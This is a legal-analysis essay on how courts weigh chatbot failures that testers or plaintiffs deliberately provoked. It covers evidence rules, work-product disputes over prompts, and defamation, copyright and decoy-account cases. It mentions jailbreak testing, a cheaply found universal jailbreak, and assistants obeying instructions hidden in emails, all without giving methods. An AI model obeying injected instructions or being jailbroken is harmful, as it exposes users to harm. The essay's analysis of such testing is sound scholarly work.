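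Whether a failure occurs only when users deliberately provoke it is a question of fact, and the developer usually holds the evidence. This is more plausible for ChatGPT's copying of news articles than for sexual role-play by Meta's chatbots. If ordinary users also encounter the failure, the defense fails here unless no reasonable safeguard existed. Even if they don't, the kind of criminal the tester was imitating may still use it to hurt someone else.

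Developers will find it hard to argue that they had no reason to expect users to provoke failures. They hire people to attack their models, publish the results and ban jailbreaking in their terms. Their position is much like that of drug companies after the 1982 Tylenol poisonings, when a company could hardly have been surprised by tampering.

Most serious disputes should come down to the remaining argument, that no reasonable safeguard would have stopped the attack. Given AISI's results, a developer can plausibly say that no design keeps experts out forever. Comparisons between models can weaken that argument. FAR.AI's software cheaply found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. That is evidence that a safer design was available, at least against cheap attacks. It does not show how much money the design would have cost xAI or how many harmless requests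 it would have made Grok refuse. The EU directive also does not treat a product as defective solely because a better one exists.

A developer that wins this argument defeats only a claim about design. A developer that knows its assistant may obey instructions hidden in emails, and cannot yet prevent it, may still have a duty to warn people before they connect the assistant to their inboxes.

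## Elicited failures as courtroom evidence

Anyone can attach a damning transcript to a complaint. If the company asks a US judge to dismiss the case, the judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they make a plausible claim. The judge screens the transcript later, when one side wants to show it to a jury or have an expert draw conclusions from it. Judges have decades of experience with tests that one side ran to win a case, though mostly tests of cars and machinery.

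### What the judge checks

Federal courts apply the Federal Rules of Evidence, and most states have similar rules. Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable, so almost any genuine transcript qualifies. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, or of misleading the jury, substantially outweighs its value as proof. An obscene or cruel output can easily turn jurors against a company even though it is weak evidence of how the product normally behaves. But because the danger must substantially outweigh the output's value as proof, the rule favors letting jurors see it.

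Rule 702 requires the side offering an expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on enough facts, and comes from reliable methods that the expert applied reliably. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges look at whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed and accepted it, how often it errs, and what standards control its use. For an expert who reports an attack success rate, the errors include those of the person or program that graded the replies. The standards should include a definition of failure that the expert set before seeing any results.

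After *Daubert* returned to the Ninth Circuit, the court added in 1995 that judges should consider whether an expert's opinion grew out of research conducted independently of the lawsuit. Work done for the lawsuit can still be admissible, but the expert needs other proof that it is reliable. A researcher who published a jailbreak method before anybody sued therefore starts in a better position than one hired by a law firm to break a particular chatbot.

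### Substantial similarity

A party that offers a test as a re-creation of the disputed event must show that the conditions of the test were substantially similar to those of the event. They need not be identical, and judges often leave minor differences for the other side to point out to the jury. The requirement is looser for a test that only illustrates a scientific principle, because such a test is not offered as evidence of how the event happened.

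Parties are tempted to call a re-creation an illustration. In *Fusco v. General Motors* (1993), a driver blamed her crash on a broken steering part, while GM argued that the crash had broken the part. GM offered films of test cars driven with the part already broken, to show how such a car would move. The appeals court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the films because they looked enough like the accident to mislead a jury, and GM had not shown that the test conditions matched those of the accident.

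An expert on chatbots could safely illustrate random sampling by asking almost any model the same harmless question ten times in front of the jury. Showing jurors a different company's chatbot discussing suicide methods with an invented teenager would be much harder to defend as an illustration, because jurors would probably treat it as evidence of what the defendant's chatbot did.

### The burning truck and the tipping Suzuki

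Two famous disputes over vehicle tests show how a staged failure can mislead. In both, the manufacturer sued the people who had publicized the tests, so the outcome did not depend on whether the tests were admissible.

In November 1992 the TV program *Dateline NBC* reported on GM pickup trucks whose fuel tanks sat outside the frame. The report showed one of the trucks catching fire after a car hit its side. NBC did not tell viewers that the testers had attached model rocket engines under the truck and set them off by remote control, so that any spilled fuel would ignite. GM found the wrecked trucks in a junkyard and sued in February 1993. It also alleged that the testers had overfilled the tank, fitted the wrong cap and understated the car's speed. NBC apologized on air the next day and agreed to pay about $2 million toward the cost of GM's investigation, and GM dropped the suit.

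A tester may have reason to add an igniter, since real crashes make sparks and the tester may want to know whether leaking fuel would burn. But the test could not show that a crash of that kind would start a fire on its own, as it appeared to on television. GM's victory over NBC also did not show that the trucks were safe. In October 1994 the US transportation secretary announced an initial finding that they had a safety defect, relying largely on records of fatal crashes. GM disputed this, and the government closed the case that December without a recall after GM agreed to put $51 million toward safety programs.

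The Suzuki dispute was about a test that changed partway through. In 1988 Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, rated the Suzuki Samurai "not acceptable" because it had tipped onto two wheels during a sharp avoidance maneuver. Suzuki sued in 1996, saying that the Samurai had repeatedly completed the usual course without tipping and that the testers had then altered the course until the vehicle tipped. Suzuki's evidence included testimony that an editor had said, "If you can't find someone to roll this car, I will." Consumers Union stood by the test and pointed out that other vehicles had completed the altered course. Suzuki replied that the drivers had steered those vehicles differently.

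A trial judge ruled for Consumers Union, but in 2002 the Ninth Circuit voted two to one to send the case to a jury because it thought jurors could find that the testers had rigged the test. The parties settled in 2004 before a jury decided the case, with no payment and no retraction. Consumers Union said it had never meant to imply that the Samurai rolls over easily in routine driving.

Red teams rework their prompts after every refusal, so altering a test until the product fails can't by itself be misconduct. It is a sensible way to find a weakness, but it is misleading when the tester presents the last version of the test as if it were the first, or uses it to describe ordinary driving. Comparing a product with its competitors also requires trying equally hard to make each one fail, which was the point of Suzuki's complaint about the steering.

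### Matching a model's conditions

A test of a chatbot can differ from the disputed conversation in ways that no film would reveal.

| Condition to match | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Model version | The developer may have fixed the failure since the event, or introduced it |
| System prompt | Grok on X judged Musk fitter than LeBron James, while the private version disagreed |
| Settings | A higher temperature can bring out replies that users of the app would almost never see |
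| Tools and filters | A model with web search can copy an article that it never memorized |
| Conversation history | A model that refuses a single request may give way after hours of talk |
| Kind of user | An account registered to a 13-year-old may have protections that an adult's lacks |

How closely a test must match ordinary use depends on the claim. Some of the publishers' experts in the OpenAI case used non-public models and developer settings. That mismatch is serious if the question is what readers saw, but not if it is whether the model had memorized an article. The law professor Matthew Sag makes a similar distinction in a brief about fair use, *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), which says courts should measure how transformative a model is by its outputs "under realistic conditions".

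In an injury case, the closest re-creation would replay the real conversation. An expert could take the transcript from a case like the Raines', cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the same version of the model write the next reply 200 times. If 150 replies contained dangerous information, the reply the user received was typical of the product in that situation. If only two did, it was unusual, though perhaps still preventable. Repeating the test with an extra safeguard switched on would help show whether a safer design was available.

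Such a replay covers only one reply at a time, because nobody can know how the user would have answered a different one. It also needs the old model, its system prompt and any memories the product had stored about the user. Usually only the developer has these, so a plaintiff should ask the court early to make the company preserve them.

### Proving that the output is real

In May 2024 Google's search engine began showing many Americans AI Overviews, machine-written summaries above the search results. Screenshots of ridiculous summaries spread quickly. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, admitted that some were real, including advice to use glue to keep cheese on pizza. But she wrote that many were fakes, including alarming ones about depression, smoking in pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars. The New York Times corrected an article that had reported one of the fakes as real, in which Google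 suggested that a depressed user jump off the Golden Gate Bridge.

Rule 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that an item is what the party offering it claims. Testimony from the person who typed the prompt may be enough, and the other side can then try to persuade the jury that the screenshot is fake. A careful tester would also record the screen and export the whole conversation from the account.

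The developer's server logs can usually settle whether an exchange took place. If complete, they show which account sent the prompt and when, what came before it, which model version produced the reply, and whether a filter intervened. They cannot show who was using the account or what that person intended. A tester who runs a downloaded model on a private computer leaves no such logs, but the other side can run the same model with the same settings and check whether it produces the same output.

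According to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats*, Judge Wang considered the 20 million logs of users' conversations relevant partly to OpenAI's claim that the Times had manipulated evidence. The logs can show whether ordinary users received copied articles without special prompting, but not how the Times made Exhibit J. OpenAI removed users' identities from the sample, and the Times's test accounts may not be in it.

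The news publishers' accusations about deleted conversations matter so much because the defendant company holds the logs. A judge can reduce this problem by letting the plaintiff's expert inspect the original records instead of relying on the company's extracts.

A proposed rule of evidence, Rule 707, would add little here. It would apply the reliability requirements of Rule 702 to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, if a human would have to be an expert to give the same evidence. A federal advisory committee published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. Under the normal rulemaking timetable, it could not take effect before December 2027.

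A jailbreak transcript would mostly fall outside the rule, because the party offering it is trying to prove that the chatbot wrote the text, not that the text is true. The rule would matter more for automated grading of chatbot replies. If a program classified 68,000 replies as harmful or harmless and a party offered the totals without an expert witness, the judge would have to decide whether the program was reliable.

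### Tremblay, Concord and the failed attempts

*Tremblay v. OpenAI* was the first case to raise the question of whether the other side can obtain a tester's negative results. Authors including Paul Tremblay, Sarah Silverman and Michael Chabon brought the case in California. Their lawyers had asked ChatGPT to summarize their books and attached the summaries to the complaint. The plaintiffs argued that the accuracy of the summaries proved OpenAI had copied the books. OpenAI asked for every prompt and output from the lawyers' testing, including those that did not support the claim, and for information about the accounts they had used.

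American lawyers can generally keep work product, the material they prepare for a lawsuit, from the other side. Zolner and Farrior, two lawyers who compared the rulings in the case, explain that this protection is stronger for opinions than for facts. An opponent can obtain factual work product by showing that it has a substantial need for the material and no reasonable way to get an equivalent. It can obtain opinion work product, which contains a lawyer's impressions and theories, only if those impressions are themselves at issue and the need is compelling.

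In June 2024 Magistrate Judge Robert Illman ordered the authors to hand everything over. He regarded the account settings and negative results as closer to bare facts, and held that the authors had in any case given up protection by putting some of their results in the complaint. The authors said OpenAI could question ChatGPT on its own. Illman answered that OpenAI could not reproduce their results without their settings and exact prompts, according to eDiscovery Today, a website about electronic evidence.

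The authors appealed to the district judge, Araceli Martinez-Olguin, who reversed the order that August. They had agreed from the start to produce the prompts behind the summaries in their complaint, so the dispute was only about the attempts they had left out. Martinez-Olguin held that because the lawyers had written the prompts, the prompts contained their opinions about "how to interrogate ChatGPT". She also found that OpenAI had shown no compelling need for the omitted attempts, according to eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs Production Order Granted*.

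Those attempts could have mattered a good deal, because a chatbot can summarize a well-known book from reviews without having been trained on the book itself. If the lawyers had asked about 50 books and attached five good summaries, and ChatGPT had invented the plots of the other 45, the five would look more like the product of reviews or luck. A long passage copied word for word is much harder to attribute to either, however many attempts it took.

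In May 2025 another judge in the same district reached a similar result in *Concord v. Anthropic*, a case brought by music publishers. The publishers had produced all the prompts and outputs they relied on, but Anthropic wanted the rest too. According to Mondaq, the court held that such material can be protected and that Anthropic's demand for all of it "goes too far" whether the material counted as fact or opinion. That reasoning is narrower than Martinez-Olguin's and leaves open whether a party could obtain less, such as the settings or the number of attempts.

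Work-product protection depends heavily on who did the testing. Inside Class Actions, a law firm's blog, contrasts these cases with *United States v. Heppner*. In that case, a New York judge ruled in February 2026 that documents a client had made with an AI tool on his own initiative were not work product, even though he later gave them to his lawyers. By the same logic, a company whose marketing staff attack a rival's chatbot may have to reveal every attempt, which it might avoid by giving the job to its lawyers.

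Developers face a similar limit on secrecy. In October 2025 the court hearing the New York cases rejected OpenAI's claim of attorney-client privilege over a spreadsheet in which employees described and evaluated prompts and ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI said its in-house lawyers had asked for the spreadsheet to help with copyright compliance, but the court found no legal advice in it, Mondaq reports.

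### The prompts behind Exhibit J

The same issue arose over the Times's own testing. Zolner and Farrior note that the New York court denied a similar request in that case in October 2024, but without prejudice, so OpenAI could ask again. In March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law, OpenAI asked Wang to order production of the prompts and outputs that the Times had used to create Exhibit J, and to let OpenAI question an expert consultant who had worked on the exhibit. Later reports of the case do not mention a ruling on that request.

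OpenAI may also have difficulty questioning the consultant. When an expert helps a party prepare but will not testify, federal procedure normally lets the opponent question that expert only in exceptional circumstances. OpenAI could argue that the Times made the consultant's work a public issue by basing its complaint on it. The Times could answer that OpenAI has the models and can run its own tests, as it has done on a large scale.

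Exhibit J presents 100 examples. The Times's method worked half the time if it took 200 attempts to obtain them, but only once in 300 if it took 30,000, which would fit OpenAI's allegation of tens of thousands. The success rate hardly affects the claim about training, so OpenAI needs the failed attempts mainly if the Times uses the exhibit to argue that readers could easily get its articles from ChatGPT. The full record of attempts would also be the best evidence for or against OpenAI's hacking charge.

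### A study withdrawn over its funding

Another dispute in the OpenAI litigation concerned who had paid for a study, *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The study measured a market and did not involve provoking a model, but the same question arises whenever a party's lawyers pay for a test. The researchers ran the text of 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction books sold on Amazon through a program that detects AI writing. Books with more than 25% detected AI text made up 20% of the titles but 11.3% of the revenue.

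The authors suing OpenAI wanted to use a study of book sales to show that AI-written books dilute the market for human ones, which bears on fair use. In the study, the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold between early 2023 and early 2026 while revenue grew 8.9-fold, so average revenue per selling book fell by more than half. In seven of eight genres, books with no detected AI text released in 2025 also earned less than those released in 2023.

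On September 23, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft asked Judge Stein to exclude the study, arguing that the authors' lawyers had funded it without disclosing it. The authors and the researchers denied the funding claim in sworn statements. On October 2 the authors gave notice that they would no longer rely on the study, and on October 6 Stein granted the motion "without opposition". PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026) reports that the one-paragraph order also struck a supplemental report by another of the authors' experts, Michael Lasinski, and did not address the funding.

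The plaintiffs withdrew the study before the court granted the motion, and the court did not find that anyone had hidden anything or that the study contained any error. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, however, states that the lawyers had failed to disclose their funding and that the plaintiffs withdrew the study after the court granted the motion.

If the lawyers did pay for the research, the judge and the other side should have known, because funding can influence which questions researchers ask and which results they publish. Disclosure matters most when outsiders cannot check the work. Chakrabarty and colleagues published their code, but the daily sales figures came from a major publisher under an agreement that forbids releasing them. They did disclose that a publisher supplied the data, and publishers also have an interest in the answer.

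### Getting a denominator without reading the lawyers' minds

There are good reasons to let lawyers experiment in private. If they had to reveal every early attempt, some would test less before suing and file weak cases that more testing might have stopped. A long series of prompts can also reveal what a lawyer considers the weak points of the case.

But Martinez-Olguin's reasoning fits the wording of the prompts better than the other material she protected. The temperature setting and the number of times the model refused reveal little about legal strategy, and Illman was more convincing on those. Martinez-Olguin's approach also encourages the wrong kind of test. Zolner and Farrior suggest that lawyers can strengthen their protection by putting more of their own impressions into the prompts, which would make the results less useful as measurements.

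The simplest compromise is for a party to disclose how many attempts it made with each model version and setting, and how many succeeded, without revealing the wording of the prompts. These counts alone can mislead if early attempts were much cruder than later ones, but they would distinguish one success in two attempts from one in 300. Under Rule 502(d), a federal judge can order that disclosing the counts does not waive protection for anything else.

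Testifying experts already have to disclose the facts and data they considered. For a test of a model, that should mean a log of every run, including preliminary runs, with the full conversation, time, model version, settings and grade. A party can get around this by having its lawyers find the prompts that work and give the expert only those. The expert should therefore also have to explain where the prompts came from, or write new ones by a stated method.

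An agreed protocol would be better still. Parties in product cases often negotiate one before a test that will destroy evidence, such as cutting open a failed part. In a case about a chatbot, the two sides would agree on the chatbot's version and settings, the number of attempts and the grading rules before either saw any results. They would probably disagree about the prompts, since the company would want ordinary ones and the plaintiff hostile ones, but a jointly chosen expert could run both sets and report the results separately. If the sides could not agree on an expert, the judge could appoint one under Rule 706.

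When a party refuses all of this, the judge can limit what it may argue. A genuine transcript can still prove that the model produced the output, and under Rule 105 the judge can instruct the jury to consider it only for that purpose. The party would keep its failed attempts private, but it could not tell the jury that the failure was common or easy to cause.

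## When the complainant or its agent wrote the prompt

A man who gets a chatbot to call him a thief has shown that it can do so, but he may not be able to sue over the accusation, because the company will argue that he invited it. Defendants made similar arguments long before chatbots existed, in cases about provoked insults, undercover customers and people who posed as tenants. Courts have been fairly willing to accept such tests as evidence of how a defendant behaves, but more reluctant to let a tester claim that the test itself injured him.

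### Inviting a false statement

A defamation plaintiff must show that a false and damaging statement about him reached someone else. If he consented to the statement, American courts generally treat it as absolutely privileged, so he loses even if the speaker acted maliciously.

*Lee v. Paulsen* (Oregon Supreme Court, 1975) is a typical case. A school board declined to renew a teacher's contract and sent his lawyer its reasons. At a public meeting the lawyer asked the board to state them, and the teacher then sued over what it said. He lost under the rule against suing over statements that the plaintiff or his agent invited. The court explained that the rule stops people from setting up a lawsuit for their own gain, though it applies even to a plaintiff who had no such plan.

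The teacher knew exactly what the board would say, which the court considered essential except in special circumstances. It contrasted him with a ship's captain who had asked his former employer for a reference. The employer wrote that the captain was "an excellent housekeeper" with little knowledge of navigation, and cast doubt on his integrity. The captain could sue, because in asking for a reference he had not asked to be libeled.

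Georgia's rule is harsher on plaintiffs. Under the Supreme Court of Georgia's *Stone v. Brooks* (1984), a plaintiff loses if he agreed to a third party's presence and solicited a statement that he had reasonable cause to suspect would be unfavorable, even if he didn't know what the statement would be.

That difference matters for chatbots because their wording varies from one reply to the next. Suppose a woman hears that a chatbot calls her a fraudster, and she has a friend watch while she asks it about herself. In Georgia she has probably invited whatever it says, but in Oregon she could argue that she did not know the exact words beforehand. If she asks alone, she has no claim over that reply in either state, because nobody else saw it.

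People may still investigate what others are saying about them. *Defenses to Defamation* quotes the American Law Institute's rule that a speaker who repeats a defamatory statement is not excused because someone was honestly inquiring into it. In an 1845 New York case that the Oregon court discussed, an agent heard that someone was accusing his principal of a crime and went to ask about it. The accuser repeated the charge, and the principal won his case. But the rule covers repetition, and a chatbot may be producing the accusation for the first time. The woman would do better to find the person who told her about it and get that person's transcript.

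Google has used the invitation argument against Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who alleges that its Bard chatbot spread false sexual assault accusations about him and linked him to a white supremacist. Google argued that Starbuck "himself elicited at least some" of the statements, which would "foreclose any claim for defamation", according to Mind Matters (2025). Claims Journal (2026) reported that a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case in July 2026. The ruling lets Starbuck proceed but does not establish that Google defamed him. Google's phrase "at least some" leaves open the possibility that other people received some of the statements without his prompting.

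### Walters v. OpenAI

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia trial court decided in May 2025, a journalist who was not acting for the plaintiff wrote the prompts. OpenAI still emphasized how he had obtained the false statement.

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes the exchange. On May 3, 2023, Frederick Riehl, who edits a gun-rights news site, wanted a summary of a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation had just filed against Washington State's attorney general. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and had read its press release. He first pasted sections of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarized them accurately, and then started a new conversation and gave ChatGPT only a link to the complaint.

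ChatGPT replied that it could not open links. Riehl entered the link again, and ChatGPT described an invented lawsuit about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer. When he asked once more whether it could read the document, it answered yes and named the defendant as Mark Walters, a radio host and Riehl's friend of more than ten years.

In its brief, OpenAI says Riehl "continued to push" after he knew the summary was wrong. He did push for a summary, but ChatGPT was the first to mention Walters and embezzlement, and Riehl asked about Walters only afterward.

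OpenAI warned users about possible errors when they signed up and again in its terms of use. It also stated under the text box that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before. Within about 90 minutes he had established that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

The court ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds, which Goldman quotes at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact without checking it. Because Walters was a public figure, he had to prove that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility, and the court found no evidence even of carelessness. It also held that Walters could not recover damages because he had conceded that he suffered no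 actual harm.

Walters (2025), in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, compared ChatGPT to a neighborhood gossip who admits that a story may not be true before passing it on. The comparison is good because a gossip's disclaimer does not stop people from believing the story, but it does not help a plaintiff much when the only listener disbelieved it. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, argues that as people come to trust AI more, courts may find it harder to assume that users are skeptical. The ruling also gives little guidance on cases where a reader believed the accusation and acted on it, such as an employer who rejected a job applicant.

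Someone who tests a chatbot for libel usually knows that chatbots invent things and often expects a false answer, so they are a poor example of a reader who was misled.

The day after the exchange, Riehl and Walters each re-entered Riehl's prompts word for word, but neither got the accusation again. OpenAI stressed this, but two failed attempts prove little. Even if each attempt had a 78% chance of producing the error, both would fail about 5% of the time. If Walters had reproduced the accusation, he would not have had a second libel to sue over, because he would have been the one reading it and had every reason to suspect that the reply would be unfavorable.

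### Who makes the copy

In copyright cases, the parties dispute whether the user or the developer made the copy. A developer can point to *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), in which a US appeals court held that the customers of a cable company's remote recording service made the recordings, not the company. The customers had chosen the programs and pressed the button. The comparison is weaker if a model had memorized a song before the user asked for it, because the recording service held no recording until a customer requested one.

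That difference mattered in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, which a Munich court decided on November 11, 2025. GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters, sued over nine songs whose lyrics ChatGPT reproduced largely word for word in reply to simple queries, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The court held OpenAI, not the user, responsible for the output. Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* explains that OpenAI had chosen the lyrics as training data, trained the models on them and designed the system that memorized them, while the user had contributed only a simple prompt.

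One can roughly measure what a prompt contributes by comparing it with the output. If a user types a five-word title and gets back 200 words of lyrics, nearly all of them came from the model. If the user pastes in the first 100 words and gets back the other 100, the model supplied half. If the user pastes in all 200 and asks the chatbot to repeat them, the output shows only that the chatbot can repeat text. The New York Times's prompts, which gave the opening of an article, fall between these extremes.

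The Munich court also found an infringement that did not depend on any user's request. According to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, the court treated the memorized lyrics inside the model as a copy. On that view, a prompt only finds a copy that already exists, so it hardly matters whether a fan or GEMA's lawyer types it. The ruling is not final, and the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at Munich's Higher Regional Court.

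### Getty's watermarks

A week earlier, in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), a High Court judge in London had examined much more closely who would type the prompts. Stability AI makes Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions. Some of the images it generated carried distorted versions of the watermark that the picture agency Getty puts on its photographs. Getty said this infringed its trademarks.

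Getty's lawyers and its expert designed experiments to show that certain prompts produced watermarks. According to Mishcon de Reya, Stability accepted that its models could produce them but called the experiments "wilful contrivance" and said that real users would want to avoid watermarks. Orrick's *Pixels at Dawn* (2025) reports that experts for both sides agreed the experiments probably overstated how often watermarks appeared. Getty had used its own captions as prompts, which biased the results.

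Kangxin's *Getty Images v Stability* explains that the judge asked whether any user in the UK had ever received an image with a watermark. Getty could not show this for later versions of the model. It won only on some early versions, according to Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI*.

Requiring only one real user to have seen a watermark sets a low threshold. If one image in a million carried a watermark and UK users made three million images, there would be a 95% chance that at least one user had seen a watermark. A test with unbiased prompts can therefore help prove that real people encountered a rare failure, provided somebody also knows how many images they made. A test that uses the agency's own captions cannot supply the failure rate for that calculation.

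Stability also argued that users controlled the output and should be held responsible for it. The judge rejected this argument and, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, held Stability responsible because it had trained the model and controlled the training data, which included watermarked photographs. The London and Munich courts used similar reasoning on this point.

The two courts treated the prompts differently because they were deciding different claims. GEMA could prove copying by showing that the lyrics were in the model, while Getty's trademark claim depended on what people in the UK had seen. Getty had also brought a copyright claim over outputs, but dropped it after Stability blocked the prompts in question, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* (2025). The High Court therefore never decided who had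 made those copies.

### When only the owner has copied

American copyright law also allows claims against a company for helping others infringe, or for profiting from infringement it could have stopped. Both kinds of claim require somebody else to have infringed. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers alleged that users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, were obtaining their lyrics. Judge Eumi Lee dismissed those claims in March 2025. MLex's *Anthropic wins dismissal of US claims in copyright case* (2025) says she found that the publishers had alleged what unidentified users "can" do, without clearly alleging that any user had done it.

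A publisher's own prompts cannot show infringement by users, because a copyright owner who asks for its own lyrics does not infringe its own copyright. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) reached a different result in April, finding that the news publishers had plausibly alleged infringement by ChatGPT's users. Plaintiffs need only a plausible allegation at that stage, so two judges can easily disagree about whether a set of examples is enough.

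The music publishers tried again and succeeded in October 2025, this time relying on Anthropic's guardrails. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the guardrails let the company analyze users' prompts and Claude's replies, which alerted it to the output of copyrighted material. A company's records of other people's conversations are much better evidence of users' conduct than any prompts the publishers could write.

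The publishers permanently dropped both claims in April 2026 with Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III with Prejudice* (2026). The trade site AI Musicpreneur links this to a Supreme Court ruling for Cox Communications that narrowed liability for other people's infringement. The publishers' separate claim that Anthropic itself copied the lyrics did not depend on infringement by users. EFF's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation in Support of Defendant* (2026) shows that Anthropic was seeking judgment without a trial that August.

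Copying prompted by a copyright owner's test can count as infringement if the defendant does it. In *Olan Mills v. Linn Photo* (1994), an investigator for a portrait studio took the studio's copyrighted photographs to a shop and asked for copies. The shop argued that the studio had authorized the copying through its investigator. A federal appeals court disagreed, because the studio had sent him to detect copying, not to permit it. A publisher's prompts could work in the same way if American courts decide that the developer, rather than the user, makes the copies a chatbot produces. If the user makes them, the publisher has only copied its own work, which is not infringement.

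### Testers who pose as tenants

Civil rights groups have long used testers to detect housing discrimination. A Black tester and a white tester with similar stories ask the same landlord about an apartment, and the group compares the answers. The testers do not want the apartment, so a landlord may argue that lying to them about it did not harm them.

The US Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982). Sylvia Coleman, a Black tester, said that a Virginia company had told her it had no apartments available while telling a white tester that it did. The Fair Housing Act forbids lying to "any person" because of race about whether housing is available. The court held that Coleman could sue even if she had expected the lie and never meant to rent. The white tester had received truthful information, so he could not sue on the same ground.

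*Havens* depends on the wording of that law, which gave Coleman a right to truthful information whatever her reason for asking. Few laws give a chatbot's user a similar right. Somebody who coaxes a model into explaining how to make a poison, for example, has no right to a refusal. But if a landlord's chatbot told Black testers that nothing was available and offered white testers a viewing, the *Havens* argument would apply directly. The testers would need to repeat the comparison to rule out chance.

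Courts have not settled how far tester standing extends beyond housing. In *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer* (2023), the Supreme Court took up the case of a disabled woman who had sued hundreds of hotels over missing accessibility information on their websites, without intending to stay in them. The Court ended the case as moot without deciding whether she had standing.

### New Mexico's decoy accounts

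A state attorney general who enforces consumer law can usually sue without having been injured, so the main dispute is over what the state's tests prove. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in 2023 and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, in 2024. His investigators had set up accounts that appeared to belong to children and recorded what happened to those accounts. The companies objected to these tests much as AI developers object to prompts written by complainants, although the tests involved social media accounts rather than chatbots.

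Snap disputed New Mexico's account of who initiated contact. The state alleged that Snapchat had suggested more than 91 users, including adults looking for sexually explicit content, to the state's decoy, "Heather". Snap called this "patently false". In its motion, as quoted in PetaPixel's *Snap Claims New Mexico Sought Child Predators on Snapchat Before Blaming Company* (2024), Snap said the state's operatives had sent many friend requests themselves, including one to a user called "nudedude_22".

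If Snap is right, the test shows much less about the danger to a child who just opens an account. It could still show what happens to one who accepts or seeks out bad company, as some teenagers do. The account's activity log should show which kind of child the investigators were imitating. In April 2025, a New Mexico court denied Snap's motion to dismiss, according to the attorney general's statement in Legal Newsline's *Attorney General Raúl Torrez Secures Major Legal Victory Against Snap Inc* (2025). The decision let the case continue but did not settle who had contacted whom.

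New Mexico used both passive and active decoy accounts in its case against Meta. Some decoys posing as children received sexually explicit images without having expressed interest in them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Jurors Weigh $2 Billion Fine in New Mexico Kid Safety Trial*. Investigators also ran an account for a fictional mother who was offering up her 13-year-old, and Meta failed to disable it. The passive accounts are better evidence of what a child may encounter. The mother's account tested whether Meta removes users who behave like criminals, which investigators could hardly test without posing as one.

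According to TechYes' *Meta new mexico jury verdict* (2026), Meta called the investigation flawed and said it had never promised teenagers absolute safety. In March 2026 a jury found against the company and awarded $375 million. KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026) reports that the jury imposed the maximum $5,000 penalty on each of two counts for 37,500 New Mexico users, about a quarter of the state's teenagers. The decoys helped to prove the case, but the penalty was based on real users. The state also relied on Meta's internal data, so it is unclear from the verdict how much the decoys persuaded the jury. Meta said it would appeal.

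### Why entrapment is the wrong defense

A company that complains about decoys or leading prompts is making an argument close to entrapment. In federal criminal law, a defendant can raise that defense if government agents induced him to commit a crime he was not already disposed to commit. Merely giving him the opportunity is not inducement. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), agents had written to a Nebraska farmer under false identities for 26 months before he ordered child pornography by mail. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he was disposed to break the law before the agents first approached him.

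The entrapment defense exists to stop the state from manufacturing crimes and then punishing people for them. It does not apply to a newspaper or a rival that tests a chatbot, and it is not a general answer to a civil claim. New Mexico is a state, but it was not prosecuting Meta for soliciting children. Any entrapment defense would belong to the three men accused of soliciting the decoys for sex. Police arrested them in May 2024, two of them at a motel where they expected to meet a 12-year-old, according to KQ2.

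The distinction between inducement and opportunity is still useful for judging a test, because the more of the failure a tester supplies, the less we can infer from the result about what would have happened without him. Riehl gave ChatGPT an opportunity to invent something and ChatGPT made up the accusation, whereas the Twitter users who told Tay to repeat a slur supplied the slur themselves.

Predisposition transfers less well. A man who broke the law only after two years of official pressure might otherwise never have done so, and it would be unfair to punish him. A developer cannot make the same argument for a model that outputs a weapon recipe only under heavy pressure, because a determined criminal may apply the same pressure.

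### Proving a behavior and claiming an injury

A tester can provide evidence of how a product behaves without having been harmed by it. The injured party may be someone else, as New Mexico's teenagers were, or the law may let a state act before anyone is hurt. In either case, the tester's part in causing the output affects only its weight as evidence.

A tester who claims that the output itself injured him needs a right that he did not give up by requesting the output. Coleman had such a right under the Fair Housing Act, and the studio in *Olan Mills* had one because it had never permitted the copying. Most people who ask a chatbot to insult them have no such right. Having an employee or a lawyer type the prompt seldom changes this, since the law generally treats an agent's request as coming from the person the agent represents. A user who followed a chatbot's advice and was harmed has a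 real injury, so his case depends on the rules about misuse.

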